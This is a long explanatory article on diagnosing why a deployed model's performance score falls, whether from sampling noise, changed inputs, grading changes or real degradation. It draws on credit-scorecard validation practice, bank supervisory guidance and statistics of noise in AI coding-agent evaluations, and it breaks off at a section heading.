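# Tracing a drop in a deployed model's performance to sampling noise, changed inputs or real degradation: from credit-risk validation to AI monitoring

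## What a fall in a monitored score can mean

Organisations that run a predictive model or an AI system usually track its performance with a score they recompute every week, month or quarter. When the score falls, they have to find out why. Banks have done this for decades with credit scorecards, the formulas that rank loan applicants by risk, and their regulators expect it. Companies that operate AI systems now face the same task, but their systems are much harder to describe than scorecards.

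Suppose a company runs an AI coding assistant that writes and repairs software on request. The company grades a sample of the assistant's answers as successes or failures. The assistant succeeded on 81% of requests in the reference period, the earlier window that sets the expected performance, and on 67% in the current period. The company also sorts the requests into routine and hard ones.

| | Reference period | Current period |
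|---|---|---|
| Routine requests, share of total | 70% | 50% |
| Routine requests, success rate | 90% | 84% |
| Hard requests, share of total | 30% | 50% |
| Hard requests, success rate | 60% | 50% |
| All requests, success rate | 81% | 67% |

The bottom row is an average weighted by the shares, which gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 for the reference period and 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 50 = 67 for the current one.

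The 14-point drop has four possible explanations. The first is chance, which could produce a gap this large if fifty requests were graded in each period, but not if ten thousand were. The second is changed inputs, since users may have started bringing harder work. The third is real degradation, meaning worse results on the same kind of request judged by the same standard. The fourth is a change in how the company scores answers. If it adopted stricter tests or replaced its AI judge (an AI model that scores another model's outputs), the same answers would get lower scores.

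Several of these explanations can be true at once. Hard requests became more common, and success also fell within both groups. Even the fall within groups does not prove that the assistant got worse, because the requests the company now classes as hard may be harder than those it classed as hard before.

### What a scorecard predicts, and how lenders measure it

In its simplest form, a credit scorecard is a table of points. According to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, a modeller building one starts with a sample that normally has at least 1,000 past accounts that turned out well, 1,000 that turned out badly and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller then looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad. Time at the present address and current level of debt are typical. Each of an applicant's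 answers earns points, and the total is the applicant's score. Scorecards with five to fifteen characteristics are common, according to *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022).

The score ranks people by their risk of turning "bad" within a fixed time. Definitions of "bad" vary. In *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, "bad" usually means more than 60 or 90 days behind on payments. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the next 24 months.

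Lenders therefore learn late whether a prediction was right. Under a 24-month definition, a loan made in January 2025 cannot count as good until January 2027. The OCC handbook puts the window for many models at 24 to 36 months and warns that waiting up to three years for a valid check may be unsafe. Banks therefore compare young loans with interim benchmarks at three, six or nine months, and sometimes count borrowers as bad at 60 days late instead of 90. A drop in a scorecard's measured performance describes borrowers the bank accepted some time ago, and today's applicants may differ from them.

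Two statistics summarise how well the scores separate borrowers who default from borrowers who do not. The KS statistic, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions:

KS = max over s of | F_bad(s) − F_good(s) |

Here F_bad(s) is the share of defaulters who score s or lower, and F_good(s) is the same share among the others. A table from a regulators' workshop (OCC, 2006) groups loans by score band. In it, 56.82% of the loans that defaulted scored 40 or lower, compared with 30.36% of those that did not. The difference of 26.46 points was the largest at any band, so KS was about 26.5.

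AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters have scores of 520 and 610 and three reliable payers have scores of 580, 640 and 700, where a low score means high risk. The defaulter has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one payer (the exception is 610 against 580), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

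Each of these numbers leaves out a good deal of information. In *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring*, Kochański (2024) constructed two hypothetical scorecards with the same AUC of 0.85 for an applicant pool with an 8% default rate. Rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth lowered the default rate among the rest to 4.02% with one scorecard and 5.15% with the other. KS reflects the separation at a single score, and in *How to Measure the Quality of Credit Scoring Models*, Řezáč and Řezáč (2011) consider it ideal only when the lender's expected cut-off is near that score.

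The same article is relevant to the fourth rival explanation. Řezáč and Řezáč write that a given scorecard should look better under a harder definition of bad, such as one that requires more days of arrears. A bank that changes its definition from 90 days to 60 can therefore expect a lower KS from the same scorecard and the same borrowers.

### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. For a scorecard, X is the applicant's attributes and Y is default or repayment. For the coding assistant, X is the request and Y is the answer that would satisfy it. The joint distribution of the two, which states how often each combination occurs, factorises in two ways:

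P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. If a bank markets aggressively to younger people, the age distribution of its clients will change, but a client of any given age and record will be as risky as before. The coding assistant has covariate shift if hard requests become more frequent but each request still calls for the same answer. Performance can still fall, because the population may have moved to a region with few examples in the training data (Wang, 2026, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*).

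Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same input now goes with a different outcome. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives an example from lending. A scorecard treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry to every file. People who had two enquiries now have three and lose points, although their true risk hasn't changed. P(X) changes here too, because everyone's enquiry count has gone up, and real cases usually combine both kinds of change. For the coding assistant, concept drift occurs when the maintainers of a software library rename a function. A request identical to last month's now needs different code, and an assistant that learned the old name gets it wrong.

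Label shift comes from the second factorisation. P(Y) changes, so an outcome becomes more or less common, while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a recession might raise the default rate from 4% to 8% while defaulters as a group and payers as a group each look as they did before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default roughly double for everyone, and an applicant whose attributes used to imply a 10% risk now carries about 19%. The bank's losses rise, but the order of the applicants is unchanged. KS and AUC also stay the same, because they compare the scores of defaulters with those of payers regardless of how many people are in each group.

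Other metrics do respond to label shift. Suppose an AI filter catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 5% of messages are malicious, about 70% of its flags are correct. If attackers lose interest and the share of malicious messages drops to 1%, only about 31% of its flags are correct. An operator who monitors this percentage would see it fall sharply, even though the filter still catches malicious messages and wrongly flags harmless ones at the same rates.

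Label shift, a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed, normally alters both P(X) and P(Y | X), so it is not a separate third possibility alongside the other two. It describes the same joint distribution factored as P(Y)P(X | Y), which is useful when the frequency of outcomes has changed but the distribution of inputs within each outcome has not.

All three terms describe the world outside the model. They are nearly enough to explain a drop in a scorecard's performance, because the points table is fixed and the same application always gets the same score. The assistant's success rate also depends on the system that produces the answers and the standard that the graders apply, and either can change while P(X, Y) stays the same.

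### How a deployed AI system differs from a scorecard

A scorecard receives the same few fields in every period, so a validator can compare the distribution of age or debt across two periods. A request to a coding assistant is free text, often with files attached, and has no fixed fields to compare. Someone at the company invented the categories "routine" and "hard", and sorting the requests differently would give a different table. Privacy also makes the comparison harder, because requests may contain material that the operator should not read freely.

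Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an AI system may show a range of behaviours under the same input conditions. If an assistant solves a given request on four runs out of five, a single graded run records either a success or a failure. This randomness, which a credit scorecard does not have, adds to the variation from which requests were sampled.

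Outcomes are also harder to establish for AI-generated code than for loans. A bank's records eventually show whether a borrower fell 90 days behind, but code can pass its tests and still ignore half of what the user asked for or leave a security hole. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and participants in their workshops complained of a lack of good reference data. Participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, without which there is no reference period for measuring a fall. Their report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how often each difficulty leads to a wrong diagnosis.

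The difference that matters most for attribution lies in the serving stack, which is everything between a user and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the user's request), the settings, the tools the model can call, the routing that decides which server or model variant handles a request, and the underlying software and hardware. Answers may get worse while the weights stay identical, for example after an engineer shortens the system prompt or a new version of the server software rounds numbers differently.

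The FDIC manual calls for banks to have controls that let only approved parties alter a model's code. AI companies routinely revise their stacks, and their customers may not hear of it. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that keeping up with vendors' rapid releases was one of their burdens. When an operator says that "the model has not changed", that may be true of the weights even if other parts of the system have changed.

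### Why the cause decides the response

Bank supervisors have long matched the response to the cause of the decline. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin to the heads of national banks, offered three responses to a deteriorating scorecard: review the lending strategy for its effect on the model, manage the cut-off score, or develop a new model. The FDIC manual adds that a bank may need to do nothing if reliable evidence shows that the change in borrowers' behaviour is small and probably brief. If the change is large and lasting, the bank can lend to a narrower group, build a model on recent data, or move the cut-off, which is one of the most common steps and often the easiest.

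Raising the cut-off can bring losses back to target after the recession described above, because the ranking still holds. It does much less for a scorecard whose ranking has decayed, because the bank would have to turn away many sound borrowers to avoid the same number of bad ones. The OCC handbook therefore advises banks to commit to performance bounds in advance and to follow a breach (a fall beyond a bound) with steps such as root-cause analysis.

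Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the same point about machine learning in general. Their example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model already predicted poorly, its developers can reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland and refit. If people with the same demographics have different chances of employment in the two states, reweighting will not help, and the developers need new labels from Maryland or additional variables. If Maryland has groups that were almost absent from the training data, the developers need to survey those groups. The nine-point drop alone does not show which of these happened, and new data are expensive.

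The company with the coding assistant has a wider range of possible responses. If chance explains the drop, it should leave the system alone and grade more answers. If users now bring harder work, the latest release may be sound, and the company can set separate targets for hard requests or invest in handling them better. If the grader has become stricter, the company should regrade the old answers by the new standard. If the system has really degraded, the company may need to reverse the last change to the serving stack, or withdraw the assistant until engineers find the fault. A wrong diagnosis could lead the company to withdraw a working product, or to tell users that their requests have become harder while a defect remains.

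Wang describes the same two risks in banking. A bank may react too little when a model has failed, or too much when its portfolio has shifted. Wang attributes both errors to diagnosis that confuses the causes or checks them in no principled order, and proposes a four-step sequence for testing chance and changed inputs before attributing a drop to the model.

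## The order in which a credit validator tests the explanations

Wang wrote the four-step framework for validators, the bank staff who check models independently of the people who build them. It applies when a scorecard's KS has fallen by more than a percentage the bank set in advance. After each of the first three steps, a numerical rule, called a gateway, determines whether the investigation stops or continues.

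### The four steps and their gateways

In step 1, the validator checks whether the drop in performance is real and large enough to matter. The validator resamples the data to get a range of plausible values for the drop, and continues only if the whole range exceeds the bank's threshold.

In step 2, the validator checks whether a change in the bank's business may explain the fall in performance, such as a new product, a closed sales channel or one segment growing faster than the others. The validator sets aside segments that exist in only one of the two periods, then reweights the reference data so that the other segments have their current proportions. If the remaining fall is within the threshold, the investigation stops.

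Borrowers can also change within a segment. For example, today's personal-loan customers may carry more debt than last year's. In step 3, the validator therefore estimates the KS the scorecard would have achieved in the reference period if its borrowers had had today's attributes. This requires a second reweighting on top of the first. The validator then applies the threshold again.

If the fall still exceeds the threshold at step 4, Wang treats it, without further calculation, as evidence that the model no longer performs adequately. The bank then reviews the model and chooses a remedy.

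| Step | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sampling noise | No statistically supported fall, or a real fall within the threshold | No further analysis |
| | A real fall that may or may not exceed the threshold | Monitor more often |
| | A fall clearly beyond the threshold | Go to step 2 |
| 2. Portfolio composition | New segments changed the KS | Monitor them separately; if they matter, give them their own cut-offs, limit their volume for a time, or eventually build them a benchmark or a model |
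| | Segments that have since closed affected the old KS | Remove them from the reference figures |
| | Continuing segments grew or shrank | Monitor by segment; revise cut-offs or approval strategy; if the change lasts, adopt a benchmark adjusted for the mix |
| | The breach remains after adjustment | Go to step 3 |
| 3. Borrowers' attributes | The breach disappears after reweighting | Stop (Wang names no remedy) |
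| | The breach remains | Go to step 4 |
| 4. Remainder | A breach that steps 2 and 3 did not explain | Recalibrate, compare with a rival model, review the inputs, redesign the segments, or redevelop the model |

Suppose a bank's threshold is a fall of 20%, and its scorecard's KS drops from 50 to 35, a fall of 30%. In step 1, the validator finds a plausible range of 24% to 36% for the fall, all beyond the threshold. In step 2, the validator removes a newly launched loan and a discontinued one, and reweights the old data to match the current product mix. The reference KS becomes 46 and the current KS 36, a fall of 22%, so the investigation continues. The second reweighting lowers the reference KS to 42. The fall from 42 to 36 is 14%, so the validator stops and records changed borrowers as the main explanation, although a six-point gap remains. If the second reweighting had left the reference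 KS at 46, the validator would have attributed the 22% fall to the model.

Wang suggests no remedy after step 3, which is awkward because a scorecard that separates today's borrowers poorly will cause bad lending decisions whatever the reason. A bank in that position could refit the scorecard on reweighted data, as Cai and colleagues suggest for changed inputs.

The other entry is recalibration, the mildest remedy in step 4. It changes the probability of default that the bank attaches to each score. KS depends only on the order of the borrowers, so a recalibration that preserves that order would correct the bank's loss forecasts but cannot raise KS to end the breach.

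### The evidence behind the framework

A single author, Wang, proposed the framework. Wang works as a model validator at Citigroup but signs the paper as an independent researcher and states that the views are not the bank's. No regulator requires the sequence, and Wang does not report that any bank uses it.

Wang argues for a fixed sequence because validators often diagnose a KS breach ad hoc, using their own judgement, so two validators could recommend different responses to the same fall. The framework builds on older methods. Statisticians have reweighted data to correct for covariate shift since at least 2000. Wang also credits Kritzinger and van Vuuren, who in 2019 adjusted the Gini coefficient, a rescaled version of AUC, for the change in accepted applicants that follows a new scorecard. Wang's own contribution is to split a change in KS into parts and connect them through gateways,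 and Wang knows of no earlier work in credit scoring that does this.

Wang tested the first three steps on ten synthetic scenarios, four each for steps 1 and 2 and two for step 3, but did not test step 4. Wang built a known cause or combination of causes into each scenario and checked that the procedure stopped or continued as it should. The results support the arithmetic, but they don't show how often a validator would reach the right answer on a real portfolio, where nobody knows the true cause, or whether the sequence does better than an experienced validator working without it.

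Wang leaves several questions to future work, including how to handle a large rise in KS, which statistical method to use for the reweighting in step 3, and whether the framework suits other types of model. Applying it to an AI assistant therefore goes beyond what Wang has tested.

### Checking the data first

The European Central Bank (ECB) has banks start with a different step. It supervises the largest banks in the euro area, many of which use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out a common set of tests that these banks run and report each year. For models that predict default, the bank begins by counting problems in the rating process.

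The validator first counts the customers whose ratings are more than 12 months old at the start of the year under review or are based on financial statements more than 24 months old. It then counts those who carry a guarantor's rating, and finally those it must leave out because of process failures, such as a missing rating or assignment to the wrong segment. It excludes all three groups from the sample. If a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 have outdated information, 200 carry a guarantor's rating and 300 are left out because of process failures, the validator would run its statistical tests on the remaining 9,000.

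The bank also counts overrides in that sample, meaning cases where staff changed the model's rating by hand. These customers stay in the sample, and the tests use their final ratings. If loan officers start making poor overrides, measured performance can fall even though the model's own ranking is as good as before.

The last count covers technical defaults, which are customers who met their obligations but are recorded as defaulters because of a data error, a payment-system failure or a processing delay. The bank completes these counts before it reports on calibration (whether predicted default rates match actual ones), discriminatory power as measured by AUC, and the stability of the ratings.

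A faulty default record can do a lot of damage to a performance score. Suppose a bank has 100,000 borrowers, 2,000 of whom default, and its scorecard has a KS of 48. A payment-system fault then marks another 1,000 borrowers as defaulters, chosen in effect at random from those who paid. A third of the recorded defaulters are now ordinary payers, and the score distribution of the "bad" group becomes a blend:

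F_recorded bad(s) = ⅔ F_bad(s) + ⅓ F_good(s)

The gap between this blend and the distribution for payers is two-thirds of the original gap at every score, so KS falls from 48 to 32 even though neither the borrowers nor the scorecard has changed.

A validator who followed Wang's four steps would probably blame the model. With thousands of defaulters, a fall of one-third is far larger than sampling noise. The product mix and the borrowers' attributes have not changed, so neither reweighting explains any of the fall, and all of it is left for step 4. With the ECB's count, the validator would find the 1,000 technical defaults before computing an AUC, and the ECB's definition of default would exclude them from the calculation.

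Errors in the inputs can mislead the validator in another way. Suppose a software fault records the income of many online applicants as zero. Step 3 would then give much more weight to the few borrowers in the reference period who really had no income. The validator might conclude that the bank now serves poorer customers, and stop testing. Wang specifies that step 3 should use only inputs defined the same way in both periods, but no step checks that the bank recorded them correctly.

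The ECB instructions let supervisors compare models across banks, so they do not replace Wang's sequence. They have no binding legal effect, and under them the bank reports every result instead of stopping at a gateway. The ECB's counts show that something is wrong with the data, but not how much of a fall in AUC it caused. A validator could sensibly do these counts before step 1 and correct the data before measuring the fall.

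The ECB's guide to internal models explains how it applies EU banking law. In the current edition, from June 2026, the ECB expects banks to set thresholds for tests of at least four things: how well predictions match outcomes, discriminatory power, overrides, and the stability of ratings over time (ECB, 2026). When a result breaches a threshold, the bank should investigate further and, if necessary, take measures such as recalibrating or changing the model.

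The guide also has a long list of minimum checks. Several of them cover causes that Wang's sequence omits:

- whether the bank has changed its definition of default
- whether the information on most borrowers is available and up to date
- whether the bank has identified and recorded every default correctly
- whether the live computer system reproduces the documented model exactly

The ECB expects banks to check the live system at least when a model is new or has changed materially. That schedule suits a points table that stays fixed for years. An AI company that revises its serving stack every week would need to repeat the check far more often.

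For models that use machine learning, banks should also use explainability techniques, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, to find the causes of a deterioration. The ECB does not count ordinary logistic regression as machine learning. The guide does not set an order for testing the possible causes, so European banks have the same freedom that Wang complains about.

### The change in US guidance

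Wang presents the framework as a way to meet SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, days after the paper appeared, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models is also no longer in force, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Wang cites that bulletin to support the point that a fall in performance may come from the lender's strategy rather than the model.

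SR 26-2 keeps the substance of the earlier advice on monitoring. A bank should evaluate whether a model performs as expected given changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions, and should compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. If it finds material errors, or deviations that persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. Changes in products and clients correspond roughly to Wang's steps 2 and 3. The agencies don't specify a statistic, a threshold or an order of tests, so the framework fits the new guidance about as well as it fitted the old.

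The guidance has weak legal force. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

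A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore doesn't cover a customer-service assistant built on a large language model, but it still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores card payments for fraud. For excluded systems, the agencies refer banks to the banks' own risk management practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this exclusion and a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes from the 2011 guidance.

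The OCC (2026) wrote in its bulletin on the new guidance that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There was no public sign of that request by early December 2026. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance and that attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

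On 4 November, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title follows a recent executive order and refers to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it includes performance monitoring among sixteen components for examiners to consider (OCC, 2026). It supplements existing practice and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. A US bank whose AI assistant starts to perform worse therefore has no binding procedure for finding out why.

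## Testing whether the drop is more than sampling noise

In step 1 of the credit framework, the validator estimates how far KS could have moved by chance. The quantity of interest is the percentage change:

%ΔKS = (KS_current − KS_reference) / KS_reference

Both values come from finite samples, and other borrowers from the same population would have given somewhat different values. Wang estimates this variation with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing one. It picks borrowers at random with replacement, so some appear more than once in a new sample and others not at all.

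In Wang's stratified bootstrap, the validator resamples defaulters and payers separately. If the reference sample has 300 defaulters and 9,700 payers, so does each new sample. The validator does the same for the current period, recomputes both KS values and records the percentage change. After 1,000 repetitions, the validator takes the middle 95% of the recorded changes as the interval and compares it with zero and with the bank's threshold.

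| 95% interval for the change in KS | Example with a threshold of −20% | Wang's classification | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes zero, lies wholly above the threshold | −12% to +4% | No statistically supported deterioration | No further analysis |
| Lies between the threshold and zero | −17% to −5% | Significant deterioration, no breach | No further analysis |
| Lies below zero, includes the threshold | −29% to −12% | Significant deterioration, breach not confirmed | Monitor more often |
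| Lies wholly below the threshold | −45% to −31% | Confirmed material breach | Go to step 2 |

Wang simulated one case for each row, with a threshold of −20%. In the first, KS fell, but the interval was wide and included zero. In the second, the whole interval lay between the threshold and zero. In the third, KS fell by 20.5%, but the interval included the threshold. A bank that looked only at the observed fall would have declared a breach, whereas Wang's rule calls for closer monitoring. In the fourth, the whole interval was well below −20%.

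### The missing row

The table has no row for an interval that includes both zero and the threshold, which small portfolios will usually produce. Suppose a bank has 200 defaulters and 4,800 payers in each period, and its KS falls from 26.5 to 21.2, a drop of exactly 20%. If the scores overlap about as much as in the regulators' table described earlier, each KS has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 3.6 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of defaulters. The 95% interval for the change then runs from about −54% to +14%, so KS may have halved or may have risen.

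When the interval includes zero, the sensible response is to record the result as inconclusive and get more data. Wang writes that in this case there is not enough evidence of a change. A validator who followed that statement would stop, as in the first row, and could leave a serious decline unexamined.

Another weakness of KS is that it tends to be too high in small samples. It is a maximum, so random bumps in the two score distributions tend to push it up. If the current period has fewer defaulters than the reference period, its KS will be inflated more, which can hide part of a real fall.

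### The ECB's test treats the old score as exact

The ECB has banks compare the current AUC with the AUC measured when the model was first validated during development. The test statistic is

S = (AUC_development − AUC_current) / s

where s is the estimated standard deviation of the current AUC. The bank also reports a p-value, the probability of a shortfall at least this large if the true AUC had not changed.

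The calculation treats the development AUC as known exactly, although it also came from a sample. Suppose the AUC was 0.80 at development and is 0.76 now, with s = 0.02. Then S = 2 and the p-value is 0.023, which looks like good evidence of a decline. If the development AUC also had a standard error of 0.02, the correct denominator would be √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028. S would drop to 1.41 and the p-value would rise to 0.079. Ignoring the error in the development AUC makes little difference when the development sample was much larger than the current one. Banks also have to report the variance of the development AUC, so a supervisor can redo the calculation.

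Wang's bootstrap resamples both periods, which avoids this problem. It also compares the fall with a threshold, whereas the ECB's test compares it only with zero. In a very large portfolio with s = 0.002, a fall from 0.800 to 0.795 gives S = 2.5, which is statistically significant but may not matter in practice.

For portfolios with few defaults, the ECB lets banks combine the latest year's data with that of the two years before. This makes the estimate steadier but less sensitive to a sharp fall in the latest year.

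Insurers have a similar test for their pricing models. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) derives the large-sample distribution of the Gini score and uses a bootstrap to estimate its variance. Insurers have good reason to check for noise before refitting a pricing model, because refitting can change many customers' premiums.

### How many requests the coding assistant needs

The coding assistant's success rate fell from 81% to 67%, a relative fall of 17.3%. Suppose the company's threshold is a relative fall of 15%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 68.9%. With n graded requests in each period, the standard error of the relative change is approximately

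SE ≈ (p_cur / p_ref) × √[ (1 − p_ref)/(n·p_ref) + (1 − p_cur)/(n·p_cur) ]

where p_ref and p_cur are the two success rates. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of −17.3%.

| Graded requests per period | 95% interval for the relative change | Result under Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −36.8% to +2.3% | No matching row |
| 200 | −27% to −7.5% | Breach not confirmed |
| 2,000 | −20.4% to −14.2% | Breach not confirmed |
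| 10,000 | −18.7% to −15.9% | Breach confirmed |

The observed fall is the same in every row. It takes far less data to show that the success rate fell at all than to show that it fell by more than 15%. If the true rates are 81% and 67%, the company needs about 150 requests per period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall, and about 7,500 per period for the same chance of showing that the fall exceeds 15%.

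Wang's rule for the two middle rows is to monitor more often, which helps only if it brings in more data. A company that grades 2,000 requests a month and switches to weekly reports of 500 will get wider intervals. An AI company can do better by grading more of its stored requests from both periods, whereas a bank has to wait for more borrowers to default.

The formula assumes that the graded requests are independent of one another, that nothing else varies from week to week, and that the company tests one metric once. These assumptions are often wrong for AI systems.

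### Variation between runs

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, can score very differently from run to run by chance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, reports that one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started each run in the same state.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and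 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, although in theory it should make a model repeat itself exactly. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to rounding errors, which depend on the hardware, the software and even the other requests that the server processes in the same batch.

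The intervals for the coding assistant already include this variation. Each request ran once, so its result reflects both the difficulty of the request and the luck of that run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two parts. If an operator runs each of n requests K times and averages the results, the variance of the overall score is

[ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n

x is the assistant's true chance of success on a request, Var(x) is how much that chance varies between requests, and E(σ²) is the average variance of a single run. More runs per request shrink only the contribution from E(σ²). In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Compared with one run per request, four runs halve the total variance, and unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it.

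The shares of noise that come from rerunning the model and from the choice of problems differ between evaluations. For one agent with a 34.4% success rate, Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula for 500 independent problems gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, so about half of the variance came from the runs and half from the choice of problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared questions. Variation between repeated answers to the same question was typically larger than variation from the choice of questions, which makes repeated runs especially useful when both periods use identical inputs.

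Repeated runs can require a lot of computation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference on their benchmark takes 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At 500 problems per run, 36 runs amount to 18,000 attempts per agent.

### Requests from the same user or session

A developer who works on one unusual codebase may send the assistant thirty requests in an afternoon. If the assistant handles that codebase badly, many of them will fail for the same reason. The thirty requests therefore carry less information than thirty from different people.

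A simple formula from survey statistics gives the cost. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between the results of two requests from the same user is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the company's 10,000 graded requests per period came from 1,000 users who sent ten each, with different users in the two periods and ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 10,000 requests give about as much precision as 2,700 independent ones. The interval for the relative change, which ran from −18.7% to −15.9%, widens to run from −19.9% to −14.6%. It now includes the threshold, so the company can no longer confirm the breach.

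Real users send different numbers of requests, so Miller recommends computing a clustered standard error directly from the data:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the result of request i from user c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every pair of requests from the same user. If a user's results tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. If results within a user are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives about the same value as SE.

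The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from models made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was almost twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

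*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that confidence intervals can be far too narrow when they ignore how test problems are grouped. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Software problems from the same code repository were much less alike, with a median correlation of about 0.03. Concentrating 40 of them in two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

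Clustered standard errors need many clusters to work well, because the formula uses the sampled clusters to estimate how much clusters vary. Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. A company that gets most of its traffic from two or three large customers would have the same problem. Qiu instead estimates ρ from separate data with more clusters and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage for single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. An operator could estimate ρ from a long reference period, if users' requests are about as alike now as they were then.

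### Variation from the infrastructure

Some random variation affects every request in a period at once. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the extra resources also let the agent use approaches that the tighter limits ruled out.

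Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but it has not measured this effect. It points out that infrastructure variation adds to the usual statistical error.

Grading more requests does not remove this variation, because all the requests in a slow week share the same slowdown. Suppose server conditions make the coding assistant's success rate vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each period is one week long. Even with an unlimited number of graded requests, the 95% interval for the relative change would run from about −20.4% to −14.1%. The company could never confirm a breach by comparing two single weeks. It would have to compare several weeks with several others, and use the ordinary differences between weeks in the reference period to judge how unusual the current weeks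 are.

It is reasonable to call this variation noise only while it is temporary. Users of an overloaded server get worse results, and if the overload persists, the serving stack has degraded.

### Many metrics and repeated checks

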